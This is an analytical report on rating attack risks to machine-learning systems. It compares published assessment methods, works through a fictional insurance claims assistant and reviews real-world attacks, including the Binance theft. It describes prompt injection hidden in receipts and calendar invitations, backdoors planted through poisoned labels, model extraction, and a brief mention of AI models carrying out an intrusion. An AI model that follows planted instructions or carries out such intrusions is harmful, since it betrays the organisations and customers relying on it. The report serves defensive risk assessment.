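Other rules infer what an attacker knows from what the attacker can access. An attacker who can read the model's file knows the model, and if the model is public, every attacker knows it. The graph can therefore show how a weak password on one server leads to a much better attack on a model that runs on another.

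The method rates each route by multiplying its likelihood by its impact. Each flaw in ordinary software gets a likelihood of 0.71, 0.61 or 0.35, depending on how complex it is to exploit. Attacks on the model get one of the same three numbers, depending on how well they perform. All other facts count as certain. The method multiplies the likelihoods along a route, because every step has to work. If two routes with likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.4 lead to the same place, the combined likelihood is 0.5 + 0.4 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 0.7.

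Bitton and colleagues demonstrated this on an invented company network with a model that the company retrains every hour. The program found two routes to a wrong answer:

| Route | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the prediction service and search for an input that fools it | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Take over the web server, break into the feature store from there and poison the training data | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

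Poisoning has twice the impact of the queries because it can also make the model useless, but it carries half the risk because three conditions must be met for it to succeed. The company should therefore address the queries first.

This conclusion is uncertain because the paper's formula and worked example disagree. The formula assigns a likelihood of 0.35 to attacks that perform well, while the example assigns it to one that performs poorly. The example makes more sense, but following the formula would mean using 0.71 for the poisoning step, which would raise that route's risk to 0.20, the same as the other route's. The three likelihoods also come from CVSS's scoring formula, not from counts of successful attacks, so a risk of 0.20 doesn't mean that one attack in five succeeds.

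The graph is still useful without the numbers, because it shows the company that fixing the web server would close the poisoning route but would not affect the queries.

### A questionnaire combined with published results

An attack graph takes expertise to build. Shapira and colleagues designed FRAME for owners who know their own system well but not the research on attacking it. It works as follows:

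1. The owner chooses one attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions. Eleven ask how much harm various outcomes would do. Eighteen ask about the attacker's access and knowledge and about the system's defenses, and four describe the model. ChatGPT rewords the questions to fit the system.
2. The program converts the answers about harm and security into numbers from 0 to 1. For each attack in its list, it multiplies the security answers that matter. If an attack depends on two conditions that score 0.8 and 0.5, the result is 0.4.
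3. It rescales the results so that the most feasible attack on the list gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
4. It looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published papers and multiplies that rate by the feasibility. It does this separately for digital and physical attacks, then combines the two likelihoods.
5. It multiplies the likelihood by the impact, and then by 10.

Suppose an attack has a feasibility of 0.8, succeeded in 90% of published tests and has an impact of 0.75. Its score is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 × 10, or 5.4.

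The program also removes attacks that the chosen attacker can't carry out by giving them a score of zero. If the system returns only final answers, every attack that relies on confidence scores gets zero. White-box attacks get zero unless the attacker knows the model completely or can see inside it. These scores are based on the attacker's knowledge and access when the questionnaire is filled in, so the questions would need to be answered again if an outsider later copied the model or stole its weights.

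The paper describes an impact score that rises with the number and severity of harms, but the score from its printed formula falls as they increase. The intended formula is probably one minus the printed one. Anyone who builds the tool from the paper should check this first, because the printed formula would rank the most harmful attacks last.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems. In one, an online shop uses a model to score product reviews, and the score decides how prominently each review appears. The attacker was posing as a buyer. The highest risk score, 5.98, went to submitting many versions of a review and watching where each appeared. Preparing reviews on a surrogate model scored 5.59. Slowing the system down and copying the model both scored below 3. The shop's staff agreed with this order. They worried most about the credibility of the reviews, and expected users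 or administrators to notice a slowdown quickly.

The method can also estimate the effect of a defense. In published tests, adversarial training cut the success rate of comparable attacks to 30%, so the scores of the two leading attacks fell to 1.80 and 1.68. Both then ranked below the slowdowns, whose scores did not change.

Three specialists rated the accuracy of FRAME's rankings across the six systems at an average of 9 out of 10. However, they had already seen FRAME's results, and people tend to find a plausible list convincing once they see it. A stricter test would have asked the specialists to rank the attacks themselves, then compared their rankings with FRAME's.

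The success rates have weaknesses too. A language model extracted them from the papers, and when the researchers checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. Also, 56% of the papers concern computer vision. If the program finds no close match for a system, it uses looser ones, so a rating for an unusual text model may be based largely on experiments with quite different models.

In step 3, the most feasible attack always gets a feasibility of 1, so a well-protected system and a poorly protected one can have the same top value. The scores might also change little if an owner made every attack harder. They are therefore better for ranking the attacks on one system than for comparing two systems.

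### Scoring the safeguards

To make assessments repeatable, Huang and colleagues assess what the owner has done to protect the system rather than how capable an attacker is. An assessor opens specified files, such as a security policy or a list of software dependencies, and scores each safeguard from 0 to 3. For limits on queries, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to how people use the system. A safeguard scores 0 if the assessor finds no evidence of it.

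A program then connects the safeguards to attacks through ATLAS, MITRE's public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS describes mitigations for these techniques only in general terms, so Huang and colleagues had to decide which safeguards count towards each mitigation. They treat some safeguards as mandatory and others as alternatives to one another. The mitigation's score is that of its weakest mandatory safeguard or its strongest alternative, whichever is lower. If the mandatory safeguards score 2 and 1 and the alternatives score 0 and 3, the mitigation scores 1.

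They also divide the mitigations for each technique into core ones, which block the attack directly, and optional ones, which provide extra protection. The technique then gets the highest feasibility level for which it meets the condition:

| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 | At least one core mitigation scores 0 |
| 2 | The weakest core mitigation scores 1, or an optional one scores 0 |
| 1 | The weakest core mitigation scores 2, or an optional one scores 1 |
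| 0 | Every core mitigation scores 3 and every optional one at least 2 |

The system's owner sets the impact of each technique, also from 0 to 3. For their tests, Huang and colleagues gave every technique an impact of 2, because they could not know how other people use public software. They multiplied each technique's feasibility by its impact and added the results for 54 techniques to get a summary index with a maximum of 324.

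They applied the method to five open-source projects, using the 15 of 62 safeguards for which a public project is likely to contain evidence. They then simulated an improvement by raising up to eight safeguards in each project to the top score.

| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at feasibility 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19, 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25, 25 |
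| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30, 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42, 38 |
| Cassava Example | 324 | 266 | 54, 43 |

The index fell by 7% for KServe, which runs models on servers, and by 18% for Cassava Example, a demonstration project that classifies photographs of cassava leaves. Cassava Example had the most room to improve because it started at the index's maximum, with no visible evidence of any of the 15 safeguards. That doesn't necessarily make it dangerous, because a demonstration has little need for an incident plan, and a company that used the code might have one elsewhere.

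The worst-case rating stayed at 6, the highest possible in the test, for every project. A single missing core mitigation keeps a technique at feasibility 3, and the improvements did not include safeguards such as query limits and abuse detection. An owner who watched only the index could believe the system was much safer even though the easiest attacks were as easy as before.

Huang and colleagues also made two real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM. They added an automatically generated list of software components and a scan that checks new code for flaws. In each project, the feasibility of one technique out of 54 fell from 1 to 0. The effect is small, but anyone can trace it to particular files.

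These experiments test whether the ratings respond to safeguards, but not whether they predict attacks. The researchers' formal proof does not test prediction either. An automated solver checked 302 conditions, including that a stronger safeguard never raises a technique's feasibility, and found no exception. The program therefore follows its rules consistently, but the rules could still misjudge which safeguards stop an attacker.

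The risk index depends heavily on how the safeguards are combined. When the researchers treated every safeguard as mandatory, all five projects scored 324 both before and after the improvements. When they let any safeguard replace any other, the improvements lowered KServe's index from 192 to 172 and Cassava Example's from 324 to 248. Treating every safeguard as mandatory would be useless for deciding what to fix, because it rates everything as equally bad.

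### Judgment, repeatability and validation

All three methods depend on expert judgment. They differ mainly in where it enters and in how easily another person can check it.

| Method | Where judgment enters | Evidence of repeatability | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitton and colleagues | Weights, attack rules, likelihood levels | Strong agreement among eight experts | Demonstration on an invented network |
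| Shapira and colleagues | Links between attacks and conditions, the owner's answers | Fixed formulas, but answers may vary | Opinions of owners and three specialists on six systems |
| Huang and colleagues | Choice of safeguards, which mitigations are core, the owner's impact levels | Two assessors gave 60% identical scores | Response to stronger safeguards in five projects |

A computer will repeat any of these calculations exactly, so two people using the same one will get different ratings only if they enter different inputs. Huang and colleagues had a second assessor score two of the projects. The two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and differed by at most one level in 29. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results.

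That may be too optimistic. In seven of the 12 disagreements, only one assessor gave a 0. When a core mitigation depends on the safeguard, this difference decides whether the attack gets the maximum feasibility. The widest gap was over KServe's vulnerability scanning, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. The assessors tended to differ when documents described a safeguard but no file proved that anyone enforced it. Asking for a specific file in advance, such as the scanner's settings, would probably prevent many of these disagreements.

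FRAME's questions leave more room for disagreement. The question "How easy is it for the threat actor to collect similar data?" has five possible answers, from very easy to very hard, and a cautious engineer and a confident one may choose differently. An organization can easily test this by having two people complete the questionnaire separately.

Eight experts can also agree and be wrong, for instance because they have all read the same research. None of the three papers compares its ratings with later attacks, which would be the most direct test of their accuracy. An assessor can still use the ratings to compare options and explain decisions, but shouldn't present a score of 5.98 as a measured risk.

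An attack graph is best for finding out how an intruder could get from a web server to a model. FRAME gives an owner a first list of attacks to consider, and scoring safeguards suits an organization that wants to track its progress between releases. All three methods need additions for assistants built on language models. Bitton and colleagues' 2021 work on attack graphs was about predictive models, and FRAME's list of attacks leaves out prompt injection. Huang and colleagues list 62 safeguards, including a filter for malicious prompts, but that filter is not among the 15 used in their tests.

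### An illustrative example: a claims assistant

The insurer in this example is fictional, and so are its safeguards and ratings. It uses an AI assistant to handle small claims. The assistant runs on the insurer's own servers and uses a model that the insurer licensed from a supplier and fine-tuned on past claims. Neither company publishes the model's weights.

A customer uploads a claim form and receipts. The assistant reads them, retrieves the relevant policy text and decides whether the insurer should pay. It can approve payments of up to $500 and passes all other claims to an employee. The customer sees only whether the assistant has approved the claim or passed it on. The system boundary includes the uploaded documents, the policy store, the fine-tuning data, the model and the payment tool.

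Three people might attack this system. The feasibility ratings use the scale from Huang and colleagues and, for simplicity, count one core safeguard against each attack. A filter that uses handwritten rules to search uploaded documents for suspicious phrases scores 1, which gives a feasibility of 2. A second person checks a sample of the labels, and only employees in certain roles can open the weights. These two safeguards score 2 each, which gives both attacks a feasibility of 1. On the impact scale, 1 means limited harm, 2 means major harm and 3 means severe harm.

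| | Claimant | Labeling contractor | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | Uploaded documents | Fine-tuning data | Model weights |
| Time | Deployment | Training | Deployment |
| Access | Writes own documents, reads the decision | Reads and writes assigned examples | Reads the weights |
| Knowledge | The task only | Part of the data and the labeling rules | The whole model |
| Attack | Hides instructions in a receipt | Plants a backdoor that approves claims containing a chosen phrase | Recovers customers' details that the model has memorized |
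| Feasibility | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Impact | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The claimant needs only a policy and a receipt. The contractor must get the altered labels past the checker, wait for the next version of the model and then have an accomplice file claims containing the phrase. The insider can't change anything, but the past claims include medical details, so leaking them would be more serious than some wrongly paid claims. The insider could also use the weights to prepare receipts for an accomplice. The assessor should rate that attack separately from the leak, because different safeguards would stop it.

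Now suppose someone at the insurer accidentally publishes the fine-tuned weights. The insurer later removes the assistant's power to approve payments, so it only makes recommendations and an employee decides. The table shows feasibility multiplied by impact at each stage.

| Attack | At first | After the weights become public | After payment approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a receipt | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
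| Backdoor through labels | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Recovery of customers' details | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Publication helps the claimant because anyone with the weights can compute text that sways the model without using the phrases the filter looks for. The assessor therefore lowers the filter's score to 0 for this attack. The contractor benefits less, because they could use private copies of the model to find out how many altered examples a backdoor needs but would still have to get those examples past the same checker. This advantage is too small to change the rating on a four-level scale.

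The risk to customers' details increases the most. Restricting who can open the file no longer protects anything, and the attacker doesn't have to be an insider. The insurer should test how much the model reveals, and could justify a lower rating if thorough tests recover nothing.

Ending payment approval halves the impact of both attacks on payments. The hidden instructions still work on the model, but they produce a bad recommendation that an employee can reject. If employees approve every recommendation without reading the claim, the old risk returns. The change also requires staff to spend time on every small claim, and it does not reduce the risk to customers whose details may be in the weights. The total of the three ratings falls from 17 to 13, but the worst rating stays the same, which an insurer that looked only at the total might overlook.

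The products are useful only for sorting risks. The levels are ranks, so a 6 is not twice as bad as a 3. Another assessor might also reasonably give the wrongly paid claims an impact of 1.

Each published method would handle these two events differently. In the attack graph, the assessor would add the fact that the model is public, and the program would give every attacker knowledge of the model and find any new routes. In FRAME, the owner would change the answer about the attacker's knowledge, and white-box attacks would return to the list. An assessor who scores the safeguards could miss the leak unless they notice that the insurer's access rules, though unchanged on paper, no longer protect the weights.

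The attack graph does not automatically account for payment approval. Bitton and colleagues set the impact by the type of goal, such as tampering, so a wrong answer gets the same impact whether it moves money or only advises an employee. To capture the difference, the insurer would have to add the payment itself to the graph as a goal. The other two methods let the owner lower the impact directly.

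### What repeated attempts add

None of the ratings so far says how many times the attacker can try. Suppose that a receipt with hidden instructions has a 2% chance of getting a false claim approved. If every try is independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

The part in brackets is the chance that one try fails, 98%. The chance that two tries both fail is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, and each further try multiplies this by 0.98.

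| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

An attack that fails 49 times out of 50 is more likely than not to work at least once for someone who can make 50 attempts. Whether that matters depends on what a success is worth. At $500 per claim, 50 attempts would bring in $500 on average, which may not be worth the effort. If one success exposed the whole customer database, a 2% chance per attempt would be far too high.

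Real tries are not independent, however, because they all face the same model, which either has a weakness or does not. Imagine that one version of the model in ten has a weakness, and that each try against such a version works 20% of the time. The average success rate is still 2%. But at least one of 50 tries would almost certainly succeed against the weak version, and none would succeed against the other nine, so the overall chance is about 10% instead of the 64% for independent tries. If the attacker sends the same receipt 50 times to a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, the chance stays at 2%.

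The attacker can also learn. A claimant who finds that the assistant passes on every receipt from one shop will try another, so later attempts may be much better than the early ones, and the formula then gives too low a figure. But if the insurer blocks a customer after three suspicious claims, the chance under the formula is only about 6%, unless the customer can return under other names or practice first on a copy of the leaked weights.

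The published methods mostly leave out how many tries an attack needs. Huang and colleagues assume that an attacker may try repeatedly, but don't count the tries. The specialists who reviewed FRAME suggested adding a question about the number of queries an attack needs, since monitoring may catch an attacker who sends a great many. The attack graph also combines routes as if they were independent, although two routes may rely on the same flaw in the same server, and fixing it would close both.

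An assessor can run a test that resembles the real situation instead of relying on the single percentage. For the claims assistant, testers could make 50 varied attempts, improving them as they go and stopping if the insurer's monitoring detects them. Repeating the test on several versions of the model would show whether successes cluster in a few versions.

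## How assumed attackers compare with real ones

Every risk rating depends on assumptions about the attacker. Researchers who design attacks on AI often assume the attacker has a copy of the model, has a large share of its training data or can send it thousands of queries. Real attackers may have none of these advantages and may not need them.

### Printed patches and an aerial drone

An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker computes and prints so that a model misreads any scene containing it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such patches could hide a vehicle from an aerial camera. They drove a Jeep around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open desert while a professional photographer filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. The footage shows the Jeep with and without patches, some attached to it and others lying along its route.

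In the test, the attacker had full knowledge of the three models that searched the footage for vehicles. Adding the patches to images digitally cut detection to nearly zero for all three models, but the printed patches had much less effect. At about 100 feet, they could make a model locate the Jeep incorrectly and mark it as two vehicles. Higher up, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

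A surveillance aircraft would fly much higher than the drone. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would then have to be at least the size of a football field, so it could not hide anything that moves. The defender could also analyze each picture at several scales, because a patch is unlikely to work at every one.

They calculated that even a patch that fooled the model in 99% of video frames would not hide a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, the model would still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which is frequent enough to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the misses came in long runs, the vehicle could disappear for much longer.

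The models were also poorly suited to the test. None had a category for Jeeps, two were trained on satellite images of towns, and one often labeled the Jeep a building. Zhang and colleagues show example frames but give no overall detection rate for the printed patches, so it is unclear how often the patches worked at low altitude.

### Radar, speech and combined sensors

An attacker can try to confuse a radar with corner reflectors, metal shapes that appear as bright spots in the image. They are cheap and portable, and one a foot wide can obscure nearby objects. In the simulation described earlier, reflectors on the vehicles reduced detection until the researchers retrained the model, while reflectors placed randomly in the scene had no effect. Using reflectors can also attract attention, because a bright spot is usually a man-made object and the defender may send a camera.

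An attacker with a suitable transmitter could instead add false signals to the radar image that fool both people and AI. This requires tracking the radar accurately, but an attacker who could do that would have little reason to use a pattern that fools only the AI.

The researchers compared sophisticated and crude attacks most directly in a test of speaker identification, using recordings of 100 people speaking Mandarin. The sophisticated attack adds computed noise that listeners can't hear, while the crude ones change basic properties of the recording.

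| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate by 10% significantly reduced accuracy, and people could not hear the difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the computed noise, because its inventors designed it to fool speech-to-text systems. The computed noise was also the hardest change to detect. In a statistical plot of the altered clips, the crude changes formed separate clusters, while the computed noise was much harder to tell apart.

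However, the computed noise stopped working when the researchers played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. They mention a newer attack, FAKEBOB, that needs only queries and succeeded in 70–100% of tests over the air. Researchers usually run such tests in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

Combining sensors makes concealment harder, because a printed patch does not fool radar or a radio receiver. But the benefit depends on how engineers combine the results. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had radar, a camera and a laser sensor, but in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian, who was walking a bicycle, at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's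 path. Nobody had attacked the car, but an attacker who could cause such changes might get the same result. A majority vote among the sensors could also fail, since two may be wrong at once.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Defense Department than academic research implies, because other methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. They also could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples.

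The conclusion covers only concealment. The report did not study decoys, which make a system detect things that aren't there, or attackers who alter images inside the defender's network. It dates from 2022 and warned that the risk could grow as attack methods improved.

### How phishers evade a detector

Some security companies use machine learning to check whether a web page looks like a well-known brand's, as Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues explain in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023). A page that imitates a bank's login screen but has a different address is probably phishing. Criminals therefore have to make a page that victims recognize but the detector doesn't.

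Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, studied how criminals evade a commercial detector. They found 100 adversarial pages among 4,600 that the detector was unsure about. The criminals had used simple methods, such as cropping, masking or blurring images, which require no copy of the model and no mathematics.

The 100 pages are about 2% of the sample, but this doesn't mean that 2% of all phishing pages are adversarial, because the sample included only pages the detector was unsure about. It would have excluded any page that fooled the detector completely, so it may have missed the most skillful attackers. The sample is therefore good evidence that attackers use simple methods, but weaker evidence that none of them use better ones.

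Attackers face different obstacles with a network intrusion detector, which looks for signs of an attack in a company's traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains that outsiders have neither the model's gradients nor a way to query it. They also can't freely change the traffic's measured properties, because these depend on one another. For example, sending fewer packets usually changes the total amount of data. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. It considers the most practical attack to be changing the traffic blindly, without any knowledge of the model.

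Gradient-based tests can still be useful to an assessor. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which parts of the input to change. It acknowledges that a real attacker might not use gradients, but assumes the attacker would follow much the same procedure, trying random changes and keeping the best. If this is right, a gradient-based test is a quick way to estimate what a patient attacker could find by trial and error.

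### What access outsiders have

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out how often the access that attackers are assumed to have exists in practice. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, including some on who could access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. About half of the participants had models in production. The table shows the share who gave each listed answer. The rest gave another answer, such as access for employees or clients, or did not answer.

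| Part of the system | Open to outsiders | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Inputs (queries) | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

Only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders both the model and the ability to submit inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires. The share who let outsiders submit inputs, with or without the model, was 34.6%. An assessor will therefore often be right to assume that outsiders can query a system but, unless the model is public, usually wrong to assume that they have its weights.

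Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that published attacks need.

| Number of queries | Systems that allow it | Evasion papers that need it | Extraction papers that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100–1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000–100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
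| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. (The figure for systems that allow no queries is lower than in the first table, so some participants' answers were probably inconsistent.)

Most systems allow either very few queries or unlimited queries, while most of the attacks need a number in between. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24% of the systems. Reducing the number of queries to 100 would add only 5 percentage points, but reducing it to a handful could add up to 15 more.

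Research on poisoning has a similar mismatch. Most of the papers Grosse and colleagues reviewed assume an attacker can alter 10–30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of participants took that share of their data from public sources. Most took much more or much less.

Just 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model, so a low share does not make a system safe. Closed data may not be safe either. About 42% of the participants who kept their training data closed had taken at least some of it from public sources, where an outsider could have altered it before it was collected. Almost half of all participants also fine-tuned models from third parties, so they depended on the publishers' honesty.

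The survey measured the access that organizations give to outsiders, not the access an intruder could gain, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real exposure may be larger. They also did not recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The results are therefore a poor guide to email assistants and agents, which routinely read text from strangers.

### When robustness is worth its cost

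If few attackers have the access that researchers assume, an organization may not need a model that withstands the worst of them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) makes this argument with a simple cost model. A robust model resists attacks better, but it usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs and can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing power to train.

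Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the owner gives up for robustness. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. If a successful attack costs the owner the same as an ordinary mistake, and training is free, the two models cost the same when:

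z = A × p

If the original model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worthwhile only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%, a loss of less than 0.95 percentage points.

Attacks may cost much more than ordinary mistakes, however. A customer who receives a loan by mistake might return the money, but a criminal probably won't. If an attack costs r times as much, the same reasoning gives:

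z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

The table shows the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting, in percentage points, for a model that is 95% accurate.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Same cost as a mistake | 10 times the cost | 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how common attacks are and how much damage they do, and the owner often knows neither. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions to estimate how common attacks are. But if one input in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Attacks can also quickly become more common once criminals learn that they are profitable.

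They also argue that attackers usually have easier options. Someone who could alter a hospital's scans without being noticed could change a patient's diagnosis more easily by editing the medical record. Malware authors can often evade antivirus software with ordinary tools that disguise a program's contents.

Raff and colleagues also examined eight well-known cases of attacks on AI. Six were academic experiments or weaknesses reported to the owner. In a case with real criminals, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's facial recognition and obtained $77 million through false invoices. The researchers argue that fingerprints or in-person registration would have helped more than a robust model.

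Smith and Ingram similarly argue that intruders often do better with conventional methods than with mathematical ones. An intruder could, for instance, slow the model down or flood its users with false alarms. Smith and Ingram cite the work of Apruzzese, Zhang, Grosse and their colleagues, so this agreement is not independent evidence.

Raff and colleagues exempt governments, banks and commercially successful suppliers of models from their advice to ignore robustness, along with products that attackers can take apart at home. Their advice would not excuse the bank in the fraud example from testing against well-informed attackers. Researchers who studied one product that can be taken apart, the antivirus program Cylance, found text that it associated with safe files and added it to malicious ones. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable defenses for such products.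 They also expect attacks on the model to become more attractive as companies close the easier routes.

### Objections to weaker assumptions

Later evidence has weakened parts of this case. Raff and colleagues rated poisoning as unrealistic two years before the poisoning experiments with 250 documents. They also doubted that anyone would steal a model through queries, because building one would be easier. The distillation campaigns that US agencies alleged in September 2026 suggest that some companies disagree, though the scale of the campaigns is disputed.

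Defenses tested only against weak attackers have repeatedly failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got around seven of nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The defenses had blocked standard attacks by hiding the gradient, so the new attacks either approximated it or worked without it. Nasr and colleagues later had similar success against defenses for language models.

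This evidence about whether defenses work is compatible with Raff and colleagues' cost model, which addresses whether to buy one. A company could reasonably decide that a robust model isn't worth the money. But if it installs a cheap filter instead and lowers its risk rating, it still has to test the filter with adaptive attacks.

The argument that real attackers don't compute gradients is also much less reassuring for language models. An attacker can hide instructions in a calendar invitation without using gradients or knowing anything about the model's internals. Smith and Ingram point out that natural language becomes a means of attack, and that its flexibility makes attacks hard to predict. An attacker's lack of expertise rules out some of the most effective attacks on an image classifier, but it may rule out very few on an email assistant.

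### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) describes the attack, based on the company's preliminary report.

| Date | What happened | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer who wanted an AI coding tool installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software | The engineer's role and the names of colleagues |
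| September | Another engineer, after fake job interviews, ran the "employer's" code on a company computer | Control of that computer |
| October 20 | The attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool | Control over two more engineers' systems, including a token for deploying software |
| October 29 | They used stolen credentials to log in to one of those engineers' computers and ran a malicious script | Access to the service that approves transfers |

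Binance discovered the June attack, replaced the engineer's computer and reset the credentials. That ended the attackers' access, but they still knew whom to target next. The malicious code used in September was new, and the company's security software did not detect it.

The thieves used the approval service to give a program they controlled some of the account's rights, so they did not need to steal the secret key to the funds. Cybernews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 billion attack* reports that the thieves were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft. Binance and its partners froze almost half of the total.

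The attackers apparently needed control of an employee's computer before they could use the AI tool, whereas anyone could send a malicious email or calendar invitation. Public accounts do not explain what the tool did or how it gave the attackers control of other engineers' systems. They might have planted instructions for it, stolen credentials that it held, or used permissions that it had given the first engineer. Each possibility would require a different fix, so an assessor can't yet use the case to estimate how dangerous a particular kind of assistant is.

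The reports also describe this step differently. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, while ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* describes a flaw in the tool. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) says the attackers gained control of the engineers' wallets, whereas Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) says they gained control of the engineers' systems. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea rejects the accusation. Binance is still investigating and has promised reviews by independent experts.

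Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, considers Binance's internal AI tool the new element in the attack. He said the other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reused credentials, did not require a language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls.

Testing whether the tool gave correct answers would probably have missed the danger. An assessor would have had to ask what someone could do with the tool after taking over one employee's computer, and whether that employee needed a tool with so much access.

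### Whether AI helps attackers

Attackers can also use AI themselves. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure*, argue that advanced AI reduces the expertise and time an attack requires. They say it can speed up tasks such as reconnaissance, social engineering and adapting existing attacks. Their paper brings together other people's work and does not measure how much less expertise attackers now need.

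The intrusion at Hugging Face, which a group of AI models carried out, is stronger evidence that models can supply much of the skill a long attack requires. However, a criminal may not have models as capable or as much computing power to run them.

Evidence from recorded crimes is weaker. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) attributes more than $600 million in thefts to attacks in which AI helped with deepfakes, social engineering and the search for flaws. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026) describes a $4.7 million theft in which attackers used AI to exploit old code. Both are AI-generated summaries that do not represent the OECD's official views, and neither establishes whether the thieves would have failed without AI.

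There is no public evidence that the Binance thieves used AI of their own. Before Binance published its report, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) quoted Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi, who saw no sign of it. Magalhaes also said that AI had made weaknesses easy to find, while people still fix them at human speed.

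Binance co-founder Changpeng Zhao also believes that AI makes hacking easier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*. But Zhao is a shareholder and has an interest in presenting the theft as part of a wider problem.

Lack of skill was probably never the main obstacle to attacking models, because free libraries such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox could already compute gradients for anyone with the weights. Help from AI does not give an outsider those weights, raise a bank's query limit or make a printed patch visible from 25,000 feet.

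AI can help an attacker break in by conventional means, and an intruder who steals the model's weights can then carry out a white-box attack. Raff and colleagues considered robust models most useful to companies that have already suffered a breach. If AI makes breaches more common, more organizations will be in that position.

An assessor should therefore be reluctant to lower a rating because an attack takes expertise. Limits on access are a better reason to lower it. If an attack needs 15,000 queries and the system blocks an account after 100, an attacker with AI still needs a way to send the rest.
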